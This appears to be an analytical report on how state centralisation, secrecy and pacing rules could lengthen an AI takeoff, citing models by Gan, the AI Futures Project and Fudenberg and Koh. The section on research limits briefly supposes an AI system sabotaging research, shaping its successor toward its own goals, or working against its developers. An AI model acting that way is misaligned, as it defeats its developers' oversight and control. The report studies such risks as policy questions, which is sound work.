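A developer can keep a model's weights on a few guarded servers, which makes them easier to protect than the methods and know-how behind the model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended RAND's security levels to this knowledge, which is held in code, documents, messages and people's heads. A researcher can pass on an important part of it in a short conversation, so protecting it means restricting how people work.

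The main tool for secrecy is the compartment, an area of work whose results only listed people may see. At level 2 a compartment is little more than a habit of telling colleagues only what they need to know. Level 3 makes the lists formal and bans personal devices from AI research. At level 4 the most sensitive work moves to networks with no internet connection, and researchers may no longer use AI coding assistants that run on outside servers. At level 5 nobody may work in more than one of the top compartments or work remotely on the protected methods, and staff may have to live on site.

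Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect security levels 4 and 5 to reshape how an organisation operates. They consulted 20 specialists, only one of whom had expertise in AI research. The specialists disagreed about whether the highest levels were worth the burden, but those who favoured strong security generally did not dispute that the burden was heavy. This judgement was qualitative, so it provides no percentage for the takeoff formula.

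The strictest measures might also come too late to slow the project much. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that the isolated facilities of level 5 can take years to build and accredit. If a project began building them at the start of an 18-month takeoff, the takeoff might end before they were ready. AI labour could shorten the wait. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to AI 2027, forecasts that the leading company in that scenario reaches level 5 for both weights and algorithmic secrets by December 2027.

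### Compartments inside the project

The takeoff formula gives a rough idea of how much compartments could slow the project. Suppose the merged project split into three sealed teams, each with a third of the chips and no access to the others' results. Takeoff would last 18 months again, because the teams would be in the same position as the three companies before the merger. If each team got half the benefit of the other two teams' research, takeoff would last 14.4 months.

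Real compartments usually divide work by subject, which could be worse because a researcher who knows about a new model design may never hear of the training method that would make it useful. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that the ban on working across top compartments is especially difficult in AI research, because researchers often need to combine insights from several areas.

The physicist Richard Feynman gave an example of secrecy slowing work at wartime Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb. The young technicians who ran its calculations solved three problems in nine months without knowing what the numbers were for. After Feynman got permission to tell them, they solved nine problems in three months. He attributed this to their new enthusiasm, but they had also found better ways to organise the calculations, so the ninefold increase may overstate how much secrecy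 had slowed them.

Compartments create a further difficulty when a project uses AI researchers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that an AI assistant that can read the whole codebase may reveal one team's secrets to another. The project could give each compartment its own assistant, or keep sensitive results out of the training data. Either choice would give the AI researchers access to less information than the project as a whole has, which would weaken recursive self-improvement. But software can enforce limits on AI systems more precisely than on people, and a new copy of a model doesn't need a background investigation.

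### Secrecy between developers and against rivals

Strict secrecy could slow takeoff even if the government didn't merge any developers. Suppose three developers are on course for an 18-month takeoff and already get half the benefit of each other's research. If new security rules stopped all leaks between them, each would have to rely on its own work, and takeoff would last 22.1 months. That is the same delay as if every developer had halved its research share.

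The same secrecy rules would also slow rivals that copy the project's work. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that from 2012 to 2023 the compute needed for a given level of language-model performance halved about every eight months. A year of such improvements is worth roughly as much as tripling the number of chips, so a foreign rival that could no longer steal the improvements would lose a great deal. Secrecy could therefore widen the leading project's lead even while slowing the project down. However, according to Forethought, a single national project might also attract earlier and more serious attempts at theft.

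### Invention secrecy in the Second World War

*The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) studies compulsory secrecy in the United States during the Second World War, when the Patent Office ordered more than 11,000 patent applications, about one in every 25, to be kept secret. Owners could not reveal their inventions without permission and had no right of appeal. At the height of the war, the orders covered more than half of all applications in the most affected fields, which included radar, cryptography and synthetic rubber.

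Officials chose the more important inventions for secrecy, so simply comparing secret and open patents would be misleading. Gross instead used differences in how long inventions were kept secret. The government lifted nearly all the secrecy orders together in November 1945, so an invention from 1940 might have stayed secret for years and one from 1945 for only months. Gross compared secret patents with others from the same field and year, and checked whether the difference changed with the filing date.

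Secrecy slowed follow-on invention for firms outside the government's wartime research programme. Secret patents from 1945 were nearly 15 percent more likely than those from 1940 to receive at least one citation from a later patent. The difference came from inventions that followed three or four years after the original, and then faded. Gross interprets this as a "lost generation" of follow-on work rather than a permanent loss of knowledge. Citations are a rough measure, and US patents only began to list them in 1947, but Gross found a similar pattern in the spread of new technical words through patent titles. The firms that received the most secrecy orders also moved their patenting into other fields, and the shift lasted until at least 1960.

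Firms that held government research contracts showed no detectable loss of citations. They could ask for permission to share secret inventions, especially with military suppliers, and they had the government as a customer. This is moderately encouraging for a state project because it suggests that secrecy would mostly harm researchers outside the project, provided that information can still move inside it. The study does not test secrecy between teams in the same project. Its 15 percent figure cannot be used in the takeoff formula because it measures citations over decades, not the pace of research.

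The programme did keep secrets, in that new terms from the secret patents rarely appeared in books or other patents until the secrecy orders ended. It was also biased towards caution, and one official said the natural tendency was to "play it safe". Any one of four reviewing agencies could trigger a secrecy order, but all four had to agree before the Patent Office could lift it, which took two to six months. A state project could easily reproduce this bias.

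### State ownership and lost competition

State ownership by itself seems to reduce productivity only slowly. *Productivity Growth and Firm Ownership* (Ehrlich et al., 1994) compared 23 international airlines between 1973 and 1983. It estimated that a change from full state to full private ownership would raise productivity growth by 1.6 to 2 percent a year in the long run, with no clear effect in the short run. Over 18 months, even the long-run figure adds up to about 3 percent, far below the 42 percent that would cancel the gain from pooling. But airlines are a poor guide to research laboratories, and these were established businesses rather than companies going through a forced merger.

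The loss of competition could matter more than bureaucracy or secrecy. Bostrom writes that with an ordinary technology, some competition tends to bring faster progress than a monopoly. A company that makes a bad bet has to correct it because it loses ground to rivals, while a state monopoly can stick with a bad bet for longer. Forethought points out that teams within one project might still race each other. That would preserve some of the competitive pressure, but only if the project's directors gave the losing team's chips to the winner.

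### Would the project be slower overall?

In their analysis for Forethought, Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson found the net effect of centralisation on the speed of American AI progress unclear. Several readers were more pessimistic. One expected centralisation to slow progress massively and compared AI with nuclear fusion. In this reader's account, many fusion projects were learning quickly in the 1960s, until the field centralised and progress became very slow. Another reader replied that fusion probably centralised because it was hard, and that the materials of the time would have held it back anyway.

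A third reader argued that research speed depends on thousands of small decisions about hiring, code and experiments, so a badly run organisation might make less progress than a well-run one with a tenth of its budget. In Gan's model, ten times the research compute gives 3.2 times the pace, so bad management would have to destroy 68 percent of productivity to cancel the gain. That is a large loss, but merging three developers would provide much less than ten times the compute, so a smaller loss would cancel the gain from a merger. A Forethought author tentatively agreed that a merger was more likely to slow progress, but had not thought deeply about how much extra compute it would bring.

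The usual reply is that wartime projects escaped normal bureaucracy. Bostrom notes that only a handful of congressional leaders knew that the Manhattan Project existed, and Harry Truman learned of it only after Roosevelt's death. Bostrom thinks an AGI project on the same model could reach "breakneck" speed, though it might be slow to set up. But hardly anyone in the West was working on a bomb before the government stepped in. So although the Manhattan Project shows that a state can start from almost nothing and move fast, it doesn't show that a state can take over several fast companies without slowing them down. An AI project would also find it harder to avoid scrutiny, because hundreds of millions of people already use the companies' products. If it did avoid scrutiny, it would lose the public accountability that is one of the main reasons for wanting a state project.

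The pessimists have the stronger case if the merger begins when takeoff does, but their case is much weaker if the government prepares in advance. A project might lose only 10 percent of its productivity and complete takeoff in 13.4 months if it finishes reorganising before the Automated Coder arrives, keeps the companies' research managers and most of their foreign staff, and restricts information at the project's boundary rather than between its teams. A project that stopped research for six months, waited for clearances and then split its researchers into compartments could easily lose more than 25 percent and take longer than 18 months. If the developers had already been getting half the benefit of each other's research, even the well-prepared project would need 16.9 months, and the reorganisation would save only about a month.

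## How far could safety rules lengthen takeoff?

A government that wants a longer takeoff could leave the companies separate and limit how they use their chips and models. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay by the head of Anthropic, argues that even an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if developers spend the time on alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend. Under the takeoff formula, a rule would have to be strict to add a year. It would have to cut the research share from 50 percent to about 8 percent on the day the Automated Coder arrives. To add two years, it would have to cut the share to below 2 percent.

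### Four ways to limit research

The AI Futures Project set out four options in August 2026. The simplest is a temporary pause on improving frontier models, including models that companies use only internally. A regulator could enforce it by requiring companies to use their compute only for serving customers, which would leave any spare chips idle. Some progress would continue, because companies could still generate training data for later use and find cheaper ways to run existing models. The group sees a pause as a stopgap until the government has a rule under which training can resume.

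Another option is to set minimum shares of a company's compute for certain uses, for example 70 percent for outside customers and 25 percent for safety research that the company publishes. Auditors with as much access as a trusted employee would check how the company used its chips. The company would also agree not to get around the customer minimum by having an outside firm generate training data with its models and send the data back, or by training on its own records of customer use.

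The safety minimum is harder to enforce, because much research improves both safety and capability. The AI Futures Project would require companies to publish the research they do with the compute set aside for safety. A company that used this compute to make its models more capable would then pay the full cost but share the benefit with every competitor. However, companies may keep their best code and methods out of the published experiments, which would make the safety work less relevant to frontier models. The group would therefore start with a minimum of about 5 percent, adjust the publication rules until they worked, and raise the minimum later.

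A government could instead bar models from assisting AI research until at least nine months after they finish training. Auditors would have to examine what models were doing and decide whether it counted as AI research. Exceptions for testing, monitoring and safety work would be useful but would also make it easier for companies to hide forbidden work. Unlike rules based on compute shares, this rule would delay the point at which an AI system could sabotage research or shape its successor to serve its own goals.

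The last option is a cap on risk. Independent assessors inside each company would estimate the chance that its work over a coming period leads to an irreversible catastrophe, and the government would require the weighted average of their estimates to stay below a limit, such as 1 percent a month. A company could meet the limit by slowing down, but also by choosing a safer design or monitoring its models more closely. The weak point is the assessment, because companies would press the assessors for low numbers and a government could press for high ones against a company it disliked.

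A monthly cap also doesn't limit the total risk. Three companies that each ran a 1 percent risk every month would together run a total risk of about 40 percent over 17 months and about 57 percent over 28 months. The regulator would have to lower the cap as takeoff lengthened, or count on the added time to make each month safer.

In August, the AI Futures Project called the risk cap its best guess at the ideal system, but said it needed more preparation than the others. By December, Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, preferred compute limits for now.

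### What the compute shares would do

The AI Futures Project assumes that its minimums take effect when the Automated Coder arrives. These minimums leave 5 percent of compute for capability research. The group also assumes that the published safety research improves capabilities as much as another 5 percent of compute would, so the effective research share is 10 percent.

That is a fifth of the 50 percent in Gan's baseline, so M is the square root of 0.2, or 0.447, and takeoff lasts about 28 months instead of 18. If the safety research had no effect on capabilities, takeoff would last 33 months.

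The result depends moderately on how strongly research responds to compute. With a power of one quarter instead of one half, takeoff would last 24 months, and with no diminishing returns (a power of 1), it would last 31 months. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses an equation in which software progress is proportional to labour to the power 0.55 times research compute to the power 0.45. Under this equation, takeoff would last about 27.6 months if the rule reduced only the compute for experiments. But AI researchers also run on chips, and if the rule cut their numbers by the same proportion, the two powers would add up to 1 and takeoff would again last 31 months.

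All these figures would be too high if Trammell is right that developers can reach a limit on how much research they can do in parallel. A company with more chips than it needs to reach that limit could lose many of them before its research slowed.

The AI Futures Project's more detailed model, like Gan's, puts most of the added time at low capability levels. The group's *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, November 2026) offers the closest comparison for the size of the delay. It roughly estimates that a 15 percent cap on the research share from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion, its term for rapid recursive self-improvement, by a year. In the takeoff formula, the same cap adds about seven months if developers start from a 50 percent share and nine if they start from 64 percent, as in an example that Larsen and Dean use. The estimates are close given how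 much the models differ. A cap imposed before the Automated Coder arrives would also delay the start of takeoff.

### Early months and late months

The compute shares add ten months, for a total of 28, and more than nine of the added months come while the models are still relatively weak. With the shares, a developer needs 24.5 months to reach the halfway point of the capability scale, compared with 15.1 months in the baseline. The second half takes 3.7 months instead of 2.9.

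The nine-month rule works differently because its effect depends on how fast models are improving. Early in takeoff, a nine-month-old model is only slightly worse than the newest one, so researchers lose little by using it. Near the end, most of the progress since the Automated Coder has happened in the previous nine months, so researchers using a nine-month-old model lose most of that progress.

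Gan's model can represent this rule by making research productivity depend on the best capability available nine months earlier. The next table includes that calculation, which treats the models used in the first nine months as equal to the Automated Coder and so slightly understates the delay.

| Rule in force throughout takeoff | First half (months) | Second half (months) | Total (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
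| None | 15.1 | 2.9 | 18.0 |
| Compute shares, with an effective 10 percent for research | 24.5 | 3.7 | 28.2 |
| Only models at least nine months old | 19.2 | 6.1 | 25.3 |
| Both | 28.6 | 6.9 | 35.5 |

The old-model rule adds less time overall, but it doubles the length of the second half. If time late in takeoff is worth much more than time early on, it could still be the better rule. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026), a forum post from November, slightly favours compute caps if a government must choose one. Politics aside, it favours combining the two, because a cap slows research immediately and a lag has longer-term benefits.

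The timing of a pause also affects how much it lengthens takeoff. In Gan's model, a six-month pause at the start of takeoff adds only 2.4 months, because chips keep arriving, but the same pause in month 15 adds 5.2 months.

The AI Futures Project values extra time most when it comes late in takeoff, partly because more capable AI can do more of the safety work. This assumes the AI can be trusted to help. If a model is already working against its developers, an extra month with it could be worth less than an extra month with a weaker model.

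Slowing down early also has practical benefits. While companies have poor security, slower progress through the lower capability levels leaves rivals less to steal or copy. Early rules also give officials and auditors practice. If a government plans to wait for the Automated Coder before acting, people may not agree that it has arrived until developers have already passed more dangerous milestones. The government may also change its mind about acting.

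### A waiting period for new models

On 30 November 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed a federal law that would include a shorter version of the old-model rule. The law would be based on risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators embedded in the companies, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing. The essay rejects stopping or pausing AI development as infeasible and undesirable.

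The speed limit would bar a company from using a significantly more capable frontier model to improve future frontier models for an initial 60 to 90 days after training it. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version on its own, as an experiment. Safety and security staff can use the new model during those two weeks, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*.

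Anthropic also postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026) reports that no safety incident prompted the delay, and that the company will extend it if its safety and security work has not progressed enough by January. In the meantime, the company found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Constantin's *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (2026) reports that it has moved dozens of technical staff from capability teams to safety and security, with more than 100 others to follow.

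The waits could add at most the length of one wait multiplied by the number of model generations. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that there are six more generations between the start of rapid self-improvement and the point at which Anthropic can no longer stop its AI. Six waits of 14 days total 84 days. Six waits of 60 to 90 days total 360 to 540 days, or roughly 12 to 18 months, which would come close to the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for in September.

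The real delay would be much shorter because research wouldn't stop during the wait. The company could keep using its previous model, and its human researchers and experiments would continue. Some of the work on the next generation would be done before the newest model was allowed to help.

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested waiting periods in the AI Futures Project's takeoff model. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. Lifland, using the same group's model, found that a wait of 60 to 90 days from January 2027 would delay top-expert-dominating AI by 3.5 to 5 months, and a two-week wait would delay it by about four weeks. These figures are medians of wide distributions. Both estimates come from one family of models, so their agreement only weakly confirms them.

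The adapted version of Gan's model gives a similar result. A 60-day wait lengthens an 18-month takeoff to 20.6 months, and a 90-day wait lengthens it to 21.5. The second half of the climb takes 4.1 to 4.5 months instead of 2.9. A wait of two or three months would therefore slow the second half more than the compute shares would, even though the compute shares add three to four times as much time to the whole takeoff.

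This assumes that the wait covers every improvement, which Lifland calls generous. Amodei's wording covers only models with significantly greater capabilities, so a company could release a series of small internal upgrades, none significant by itself, and use each one immediately. A regulator could close this gap by measuring improvement against the last model that had completed the wait, so that small upgrades counted together.

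Anthropic's six-week training delay would have an even smaller effect. In Lifland's modelling, it delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Capability research continues during the delay, so the training run can use better methods when it begins. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The commercial sacrifice is substantial, but a company can give up much of its lead without changing the length of takeoff much.

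### Rules that leave research alone

A ban on releasing a model keeps it from customers but may not slow research at all. Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until its systems for detecting misuse improve. The Straits Times reports that the company has also delayed the full internal deployment of a frontier model. Only the internal delay directly affects takeoff speed, because it keeps new capabilities from the company's own researchers.

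Takeoff would still last 18 months if a release ban left the research share at 50 percent, but 17 months if the company moved a tenth of its total compute from customers to research. But a long ban would also reduce the company's revenue, and it might then buy fewer chips. The net effect depends on how long the ban lasts compared with the time it takes to order and install new hardware.

Release bans also widen the gap between the models a company has and the models the public knows about. A rule that limits a company's researchers to older models would narrow this gap, because customers could use a new model months before the researchers could. The AI Futures Project counts this as a benefit, since the rest of society would have more time to respond.

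A minimum for safety research can leave takeoff speed unchanged for a similar reason. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) points out that a company can take the extra safety compute from either capability research or customers. If the compute comes from customers, every capability arrives on the same date as before. In Gan's baseline, a company that had to raise safety research from 5 to 25 percent of its compute could cut its customers' share from 45 to 25 percent and still finish takeoff in 18 months. The AI Futures Project's minimum for customers prevents this.

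The law Amodei wants would require companies to assess the risks each time they began training a frontier model or using one internally, and would let the government block either step as well as a commercial release. How much this slowed research would depend on how often the government used that power.

### How limits affected research elsewhere

In August 2001, President George W. Bush restricted federal funding for human embryonic stem cell research to existing cell lines. Scientists could still create and study new lines with private or state money. In *Growing Stem Cells* (2012), Jeffrey Furman, Fiona Murray and Scott Stern measured the effect by counting later papers that built on the field's key discoveries. They separated papers with American authors from the rest and compared the trend with that in RNA interference, another young field of biology, which the policy did not affect.

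American stem-cell research fell an estimated 35 to 40 percent below the level expected without the policy. Most of the shortfall came between 2001 and 2003. Researchers at elite American universities, and Americans who worked with foreign partners, then led a recovery.

A rule that reduced the pace of AI research by the same proportion throughout takeoff would lengthen it from 18 months to about 23 or 24. Paper counts are a poor measure of the speed of progress towards a goal, so this comparison gives only a sense of scale. The time the scientists took to adapt may be more informative. They needed about two years to find other money and partners, which is longer than the baseline takeoff. AI companies could probably adapt faster, because they already have money and would be looking for ways to use chips and models differently.

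In *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, first released in 2021, Philippe Aghion, Antonin Bergeaud and John Van Reenen studied French labour regulations, many of which apply only to firms with at least 50 employees. If these rules discourage innovation, firms just below the threshold should be reluctant to grow past it and have less reason to invent. The study found that the share of innovating firms dropped just below 50 employees, and that those firms' patenting responded less when demand for their exports rose.

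It used these patterns and an economic model to estimate that the regulations reduce total innovation in France by a little over 5 percent. The loss was almost entirely in incremental inventions, and radical ones hardly declined. A 5 percent reduction in pace would add about a month to an 18-month takeoff.

The French rules raised the cost of growing, while the stem-cell policy took away an input that scientists needed. This difference fits the results from the takeoff formula. Reporting duties and compliance staff would add little time to takeoff by themselves, and a rule would have to take away compute or capable models to add many months. However, neither study covers a rule designed to slow an entire technology or researchers that improve themselves.

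### Capture, cheating and lost benefits

Critics of AI regulation often suspect that the leading companies want rules because rules hurt challengers, a problem known as regulatory capture. Amodei acknowledges that Anthropic's support for regulation has drawn this accusation. The stem-cell case gives the suspicion some support, since elite institutions coped best with the restriction. Capping research at the same share of every developer's compute could also protect the leader, because a smaller developer could no longer try to catch up by putting more of its chips into research.

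The usual reply is that the rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Parekh lists this limit as part of Amodei's plan. It would spare start-ups and university laboratories but would not help a company just behind the leaders. The AI Futures Project considers compute shares safer than risk caps in this respect, because compute shares apply equally to every frontier company and a violation is easier to prove than bias in a judgement about risk.

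Enforcement is a more serious difficulty. Leicht (2026) complains in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that no one knows what pacing would mean in practice, and that supporting the idea is far easier than defending any of the flawed mechanisms for it. The AI Futures Project had proposed a mechanism about a week earlier. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that nearly every pacing rule needs audited reports of how companies use their chips. Even a waiting period needs them, because a company could run the forbidden model on unmonitored chips.

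Under this scheme, companies would log every job on their chips, sort the jobs into capability research and everything else, and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. An outside auditor would check the totals. The scheme's website, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), concedes that the basic method could not withstand the pressure of a real slowdown, but argues that further measures could limit the error to about 6 percent.

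Even an error of that size would matter under a strict rule. If it let a company secretly use 6 percent of its compute for capability research, the effective research share would rise from 10 to 16 percent and takeoff would last 25 months instead of 28. Cheating would remove about three of the ten months the rule had added, but the remaining seven would still be about twice what a well-enforced 90-day wait would add.

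Some critics think the rules are too weak. Häggström compares AI development to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon and thinks the only sensible response is to stop the car. Lifland expects that getting the risk very low would take many years, longer than the American lead over China allows without an international agreement. None of these rules adds years to takeoff in Gan's model, so people who believe safety requires years should see them as preparation for something stronger.

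The opposite complaint is that people would die because of the delay. Amodei expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and writes that his father died only a few years before a cure was found for his disease. If AI at the end of takeoff could produce such cures, the compute shares would postpone them by about ten months. But the shares would also bring some benefits forward. At any given date, customers would have 70 percent of the compute instead of the 45 percent in Gan's baseline, so doctors and scientists could make far more use of existing models.

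Gan's paper on safety compute suggests that safety rules might provide much of their protection without delaying takeoff. In one scenario, a full-speed takeoff has a 75 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. Moving compute from customers to safety research, with the largest shift at the beginning, lowers the chance to 51 percent without changing when any capability arrives. The best rule Gan tested that also cuts capability research lowers it by less than one additional percentage point. These results depend on an assumed relationship between safety compute and risk. If safety researchers instead need time to study each generation of models before the next one arrives, more compute would be a poor substitute for a slower takeoff.

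## Would intervention calm the race or start a faster one?

In September 2026 the heads of the largest AI developers said publicly that capabilities were improving too fast and that no company could slow down alone. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) describes the difficulty: "Each company can slow its own pace. None can slow the others." A common rule, which limits every developer in a country equally, could free the companies from a race that few of them seem to want. A state project would also end the race inside a country, but it might start a faster one between countries.

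### The price of one more month

Gan models the race with three equal developers, each of which chooses a research share and keeps it throughout takeoff. A catastrophe at any of them destroys the value of all three. Otherwise, each keeps its ordinary business, and one also wins a prize for commercial leadership worth three times as much as each business. Arriving earlier improves a developer's odds of winning the prize.

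In this model, slower research makes takeoff safer because safety knowledge builds up over time, so developers know more about safety when they reach each capability level. Gan measures danger as accumulated hazard, H, and the probability of a safe takeoff is e^(−H). The hurdle is the reduction in H that a developer requires to accept one more month of delay.

If three developers are level in a race, a month of delay lowers the delayed developer's expected payoff by 2.75 percent. Of this loss, 0.25 percent comes from receiving the money later and 2.5 percent from falling a month behind. Gan assumes that each month of head start multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by about 1.08. Falling a month behind therefore lowers the developer's chance of winning by about 1.7 percentage points, which accounts for the 2.5 percent loss.

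The developer gets only part of the benefit. Suppose that hazard would fall by some amount if all three developers took the extra month. One developer's own delay provides only a third of that cut, because it creates only a third of the danger. The whole cut must therefore be at least three times 2.75 percent, or about 8.3 percent, before the developer accepts the month. In general:

hurdle = N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

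N is the number of developers and r is the monthly discount rate. In the contest term, κ (0.075) measures how strongly a month's head start affects the odds, and π (one half) is the prize's share of the industry's total value. With three developers, discounting and shared danger contribute 0.75 percent and the contest contributes 7.5 percent.

Under a common rule, no developer falls behind by delaying, and the industry takes into account all of the danger it creates. The only remaining drawback of a month's delay is the 0.25 percent lost to discounting. In Gan's baseline, the chance of getting through takeoff safely is 25 percent. Developers under a common rule would accept a month's delay that raised this chance to 25.06 percent, while racing developers would turn down one that raised it to 27 percent if all of them took it.

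| Situation in Gan's model | Research share | Length of takeoff (months) | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers racing | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |
| Common rule that may add at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 | 47% |
| Two developers racing | 11% | 27.7 | 53% |
| Four or five developers racing | 95% | 14.6 | 81% |
| Three developers, no reward for arriving early | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |

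The developers would jointly choose 69 months to maximise their combined value, without counting customers or the public. A research share of 0.06 percent is close to a pause.

Competition to arrive first and the shared danger make each other worse. Together they produce an 18-month takeoff. If arriving early brought no reward, takeoff would last 55 months, even though each developer still ignored most of the danger it created. If developers still competed for that reward but each counted all of the danger it created, takeoff would last about 37 months.

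### How far the results depend on the inputs

Gan made the 18-month race an input to the model by choosing the value of κ that makes three developers settle on a 50 percent research share. The result that matters is how much a common rule would slow the same developers, which depends heavily on how dangerous takeoff is.

The 75 percent chance of catastrophe comes from the AI Futures Project's worked example. Gan also tries 25 percent, which lowers the racing hurdle to 1.7 percent and gives a takeoff of about 48 months under a common rule. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers have found median estimates of 5 to 10 percent, although these are for AI in general rather than for a full-speed takeoff. At 5 percent, the same equations imply that even a common rule would cut the research share only to about 25 percent, and takeoff would last about 22 months. The model therefore supports a slowdown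 of several years only for people who already think the danger is high.

Below about 12 percent, discounting and shared danger are enough to push developers in the model past a 50 percent research share, so a contest is no longer necessary to explain why they hurry.

Gan's conclusion also requires safety knowledge to grow with time. If it did not, a slower takeoff would only prolong exposure to dangerous models, and developers would have no reason to slow down, together or separately. The baseline length of takeoff matters less. When Gan varies it from 9 to 36 months, takeoff under a common rule lasts between 63 and 84 months.

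The model leaves out developers' revenue from customers during takeoff, which might lead them to spend less compute on research. It also assumes that each new developer brings its own compute. If each one also adds a fixed amount of danger, the share of compute that developers spend on research can fall as their number grows, although total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates.

### Why one developer's restraint achieves little

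In Gan's model, if only one of the three developers adopts the common-rule share of 0.06 percent, its two rivals cut their shares only from 50 to 35 percent, so the first arrival moves from month 18 to about month 20. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent, about a quarter of the reduction under a common rule. If one developer instead cuts its share to 10 percent, the risk falls to 68 percent, about 30 percent of the reduction achieved when all three do so and the risk falls to 52 percent.

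The rivals slow a little because the developer that stepped back is no longer a serious competitor for the prize. For small changes, however, rivals slow down when the prize is large compared with their ordinary businesses and speed up when it is small. A joint promise would not hold without enforcement, because each developer would gain by breaking it.

Some government measures could make the race faster. For example, a rule might force every racing developer to raise safety research from 5 to 25 percent of its compute. The earlier calculation held the research share fixed, and takeoff stayed at 18 months. When Gan lets developers respond, they put the remaining 75 percent into capability research, and takeoff shortens to about 15.8 months. The rule still lowers the chance of catastrophe to 54 percent, but developers offset part of the safety gain by going faster.

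Forced openness would have the opposite effect. If every developer had to publish its capability findings immediately, nobody could get ahead, and each developer would be fully exposed to the danger its own research added. In Gan's model, this slows developers to the pace they would keep under a common rule, even with no limit on research. In practice, companies would publish with delays and keep some work private. Foreign rivals could also read whatever was published, so a government worried about them is unlikely to choose this policy.

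### When rivals can hold each other back

The developers in Gan's model choose one speed and keep it, but real companies can watch a rival and respond. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any moment. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and institutions, rises steadily, but more slowly than the firms can go at top speed. The firms risk a disaster that would permanently end both their profits only while the leading firm is above the threshold.

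A firm paces when it advances exactly as fast as the threshold. Whether firms choose to pace depends on how the danger compares with the extra profit from racing. Let g be the threshold's speed as a fraction of top speed, α the rate at which a firm's own capability raises its profit, and β the rate at which its rival's capability lowers that profit. In an equilibrium, neither firm can do better by changing only its own behaviour.

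| Danger from racing | Equilibria |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β), the extra profit growth when both race | Racing, with no lasting pacing |
| Between the two limits | Both racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α, the extra profit growth from the racing firm's own progress | Pacing, but not constant racing |

In the middle case, both firms prefer joint pacing, but each will race if it expects the other to. In one of the paper's numerical examples, level firms at the threshold earn 0.40 per unit of current profit if both pace and about 0.345 if both race. If a firm slightly ahead slows down while its rival keeps racing, it earns 0.340, slightly less than if it raced too. A government might then only need to get both firms to start pacing together, after which the threat of a new race would discourage either from speeding up.

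Self-interest can be enough to make two rival firms slow down. But Fudenberg and Koh show that when the danger is low and the firms discount the future heavily enough, they will never stop racing, no matter how they threaten or reward each other. Only outside enforcement could then slow them.

Hidden progress makes pacing harder to sustain. A firm that secretly speeds up can build a lead before its rival sees the result, and it keeps that lead even if the rival then races. At intermediate levels of danger, pacing survives only if the delay between building an AI model and revealing it is short enough. Pacing fails at any delay if the danger is low, and survives any delay if the danger is high. Time in the theoretical model doesn't correspond to calendar time, so it can't be used to estimate how many weeks of delay would be too many.

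A ban on releasing models and strict secrecy around a state project, both discussed earlier, lengthen the time before rivals can see new models. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators work inside the companies and report on unreleased models, which would shorten the delay without revealing research methods. Openness may lead rivals to relax if they learn that they are far apart, but it can backfire if they learn that they are nearly level and race harder as a result.

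Better safety research has opposite effects in the two models. Fudenberg and Koh find that faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain, because a firm that follows the threshold gives up less growth. Gan finds that more productive safety research makes developers race faster, because each month of delay then removes less danger. The results differ because Fudenberg and Koh assume a line below which firms are completely safe, while in Gan's model every step carries some risk. Most accounts of alignment are closer to Gan's assumption, since nobody can yet identify such a line.

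### Fewer developers, or a calmer public one

A merger would reduce the number of competitors, which is one reason people expect a state project to calm the race. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) supports this expectation with a different model, in which firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. When more firms share the same total resources, the industry shifts resources from safety to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in disaster.

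The model also has a critical number of firms, above which they race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains in an article from the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a disaster would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well race and hope to win.

The critical number of firms also determines how a government limit on compute affects safety. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it makes AGI more dangerous depends on how many firms are competing. With few firms, extra resources can make AGI safer because firms spend some of them on safety. A compute limit could therefore lengthen takeoff and still make the resulting AI more dangerous.

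Their policy suggestions include a government project that competes with private firms instead of absorbing them. If the project credibly put safety before speed, the private firms should become more cautious too. Gan's results suggest that this effect might be small, since rivals in that model slow down only slightly when a competitor shows restraint. The government would probably also need to set rules for the private firms.

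### From companies to countries

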